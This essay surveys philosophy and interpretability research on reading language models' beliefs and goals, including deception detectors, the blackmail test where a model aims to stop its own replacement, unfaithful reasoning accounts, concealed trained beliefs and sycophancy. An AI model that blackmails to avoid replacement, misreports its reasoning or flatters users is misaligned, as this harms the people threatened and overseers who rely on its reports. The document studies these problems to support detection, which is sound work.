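Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, which aims to find a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. Ideally, researchers would have a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that moving the queen to f8 gives an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

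A list of active features would not show how the concepts fit together, but researchers have made some progress in finding these connections. In one study that Chalmers describes, they trained separate probes to find names and countries, then used another to find which name belonged with which country. They could then read off, for example, that Greg lives in Italy.

Even identifying a complete proposition doesn't establish whether the model believes it, wants it to be true or has some other attitude toward it. Chalmers notes that it is not obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Researchers can train a probe for something like belief because they know which statements are true. To train one for goals, they would need examples in which they already knew the model's goals.

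A goal can also be present without being active. People still want to pass their exams while they are asleep. Chalmers suggests that a network's weights would hold lasting attitudes like this, while its activations would hold the active ones. A log of activations from ordinary conversations might therefore not show a goal that becomes active only when someone threatens to replace the model.

The model's written reasoning can leave out important attitudes, and researchers have found that models often give false accounts of why they produced an answer. Reading it may therefore not be an easier way to find the model's goals, even though it is already in sentences and sometimes mentions goals directly.

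### Three ways to deal with the surroundings

Externalism raises another problem for a thought log. Suppose the log of the blackmail test contained the entry "Goal: Kyle cancels the replacement". Kyle does not exist, but a copy of the model that received the same emails at a real company would go through the same steps and have a goal about a real man. Chalmers suggests three ways to handle such cases.

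The interpreter could use facts about the surroundings as well as the computation. They would then record in the log from the real company that the name refers to the man, and in the log from the test that it refers to nobody. This gives the fullest answer, but it may be unclear which facts to include, and some may be unknown.

Alternatively, the interpreter could record only narrow content, which the two copies share. Their logs would then be the same and equally useful for predicting the next email, but nobody could tell from them whether a real person was about to receive a threat.

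As a compromise, Chalmers suggests using facts about the surroundings when they are available and fairly narrow descriptions when they are not. The entry about Kyle, for example, could read "the executive who, according to these emails, is in charge of the replacement". This seems the best choice for most purposes, because investigators can use such a description to predict the model's actions and can check it against the world.

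### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Even when the surroundings are fully known, it can be hard to say what a model was trying to do. This is a problem for anyone building a deception detector, which would use a model's activations or answers to tell when it is trying to mislead someone. To test the detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has suitable examples yet.

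Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect looks like a twig but isn't trying to fool anyone. A dog that whines at the door may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the bluff depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. To show that a language model is also deceiving strategically, researchers have to know something about both its beliefs and its goals.

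We can often work out an agent's beliefs, goals or actions if we know the other two. Smith and colleagues point out that this works fairly well for animals, because we can usually assume that they want things like food, safety or a mate. Researchers can see what a language model does, but they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals.

In one of their examples, a test tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House and that there has been a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answers that they are. Several combinations of belief and goal would explain this:

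| The model believes | The model wants | Is it deceiving anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| The President is asking | To hide the breach | Yes |
| This is a story | To write a good scene | No |
| This is a test of AI systems | To play the part it was given | No |

Gemini's reply described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. But the question itself could have prompted this guess, so it doesn't show what Gemini believed when it replied to the President.

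A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. In the less plausible scenarios, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. They think Gemini may have come to believe that it was Qwen. If so, "I am Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie, and a good deception detector should not flag it.

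The blackmail test has the same problem. If the model took the emails to be real, the effect of the "desperate" vector shows how it might treat a person it wanted to stop. If it took them to be a story, the effect shows how it writes about desperate characters.

### Training in a known answer

Researchers could try to avoid this uncertainty by training a belief or goal into a model and then checking whether their methods find it. One technique is to train the model on many generated documents that treat a false claim as true. Smith and colleagues had hoped this would solve the problem, but now think it does not. Researchers still have to find out whether the model has adopted the belief, using the same methods as for any other model. Other researchers found that the technique sometimes fails, especially with implausible claims.

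Teaching the model to conceal the belief makes the test more realistic, but then questioning the model no longer shows whether it has the belief. Researchers can partly solve this problem by choosing a belief that also affects the model's behaviour in other ways. In one experiment, they trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender and not to reveal this, but the belief still affected how the models behaved.

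Knowing what a model was rewarded for also doesn't establish what goal it learned. The coin agent's developers rewarded it for reaching the coin, but it learned to go right. Similarly, developers who reward a language model for flattery can't tell from the reward alone whether it learned to please people, to use warm words or to agree with the last thing it read. They would have to test it in situations where these goals lead to different replies. If investigators found a feature labelled "flattery", the label would match the developers' intention, but only such tests could show that it also matched the model's goal.

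Some researchers label examples by whether the model's written reasoning mentions an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues regard this as useful for current models, but it labels as honest any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention. A detector could also score well by learning to recognise the wording of the reasoning. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying models that use tools, because an action can contradict what the model says. If a model says it has deleted a file but then opens it, that is better evidence of what it believed than two conflicting statements would be.

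None of this shows that deception detectors fail. One trained on simple lies might also work on strategic deception, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody could demonstrate this without secure examples of strategic deception.

### Whether to look inside or watch what the model does

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that present methods of examining internal states cannot identify attitudes on their own, and suggest that even perfect access to a model's internals might not be enough. One of their reasons is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that her client is innocent without believing it. She would say the same things at the trial either way. We could tell the two attitudes apart by changing the stakes, for example by asking whether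 she would lend him her savings. A probe trained on true and false sentences in one setting cannot distinguish them.

They recommend testing a model with different instructions, kinds of request, tools and conversation histories. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience: nobody would discover that birds fly by studying a single ostrich feather.

In *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that behaviour can mislead too. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof, but he was responding to small movements that people made without realising. When a child passes a psychological test, we have good reason to think that the child's brain works much like an adult's, but we have no such reason with a language model. Grzankowski therefore thinks we have to look at how the model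 produces its answers.

These positions can be combined. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed Hans's method by having people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves, so a well-chosen test of behaviour can reveal something about the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism can in turn suggest which tests to run. Goldstein and Levinstein also hold that beliefs and desires require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but only inconclusive evidence, from behaviour in games, that the models have the dispositions.

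Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are more sceptical about looking for mental states inside a model. They argue that a mental state can be present when these methods find nothing, and that finding something does not show that a mental state is present. To support the second claim, they give the example of a unit in an image classifier that responds most to a certain picture. Researchers look at the picture, see a dog's snout and call the unit a snout detector. But the picture is only an arrangement of pixels until something makes it a picture of a snout. They accept that a causal link or a resemblance might do this, but object that the methods for finding the unit do not supply one.

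For the first claim, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain has a module containing the rules of grammar. She normally produces sentences using quick shortcuts, which the module only occasionally checks and corrects. A recording of her brain while she was speaking would show the shortcuts but not the rules. They hold that she is still following the rules, because the rules shaped the shortcuts. They add that the module could just as well be outside her head, for example in a linguist who corrects her.

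The same reasoning could apply to sycophancy. Suppose human raters preferred flattering answers, and training gave a model many separate habits that tend to please people. The model might have no feature that represents pleasing anyone. On Cappelen and Dever's view, it might still be trying to please, because the raters' preferences shaped its habits, but on a view that requires an internal target, it would not be. Whichever view is right, investigators should expect the habits to fail with users whose tastes differ from the raters'. A model with an internal target of pleasing users would adapt to them, as long as it could tell what they liked.

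### What an investigator could report

Suppose a company uses a language model to review business plans, and an investigator finds a feature that is often active when the model praises weak plans. The figures below are invented.

A researcher who has only activation evidence could write that a feature is more active when the model praises weak plans than when it criticises them. She should also check whether the feature is active on stories about flatterers. If it is, it may represent the concept of flattery. If it isn't, it may mark the model's own praise, or something that often accompanies praise, such as a friendly tone. Neither result would justify writing that the feature causes the praise or that the model wants to flatter anyone.

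When she then amplifies the feature, the share of weak plans the model praises rises from 30% to 80%. When she suppresses it, the share falls to 5%. Changes of the same size in random directions make little difference. She can now write that, in these conversations, the feature makes the model more likely to praise weak plans. But amplifying it may also have raised the model's estimate of how good the plans are. To check this, she could ask the model to forecast each company's sales in a separate task where only accuracy matters. If amplifying the feature also raises the forecasts, it probably affects the model's beliefs about the plans. If the forecasts stay low while the praise increases, the model is probably praising plans it predicts will fail.

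Testing the feature in new settings can show what the praise is for. For example, some users could be investors whose earlier messages imply that they want a reason to reject a plan. If amplifying the feature makes the model praise plans to these users too, "habit of praising" is a better label than "sycophancy". If it makes the model criticise even good plans, the feature seems to serve an aim to please. She should also try other tasks, including some where the model has to act to please the user, and look for signs that the model regards the conversations as fiction or as tests.

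If the results hold up, she could write, "In the settings tested, the model tries to please whoever it believes it is addressing, and this feature helps it do so." That description also applies to a copy of the model that is answering an automated test with no investor involved. To write that the model was trying to please a particular investor, she would also have to know who sent the messages.
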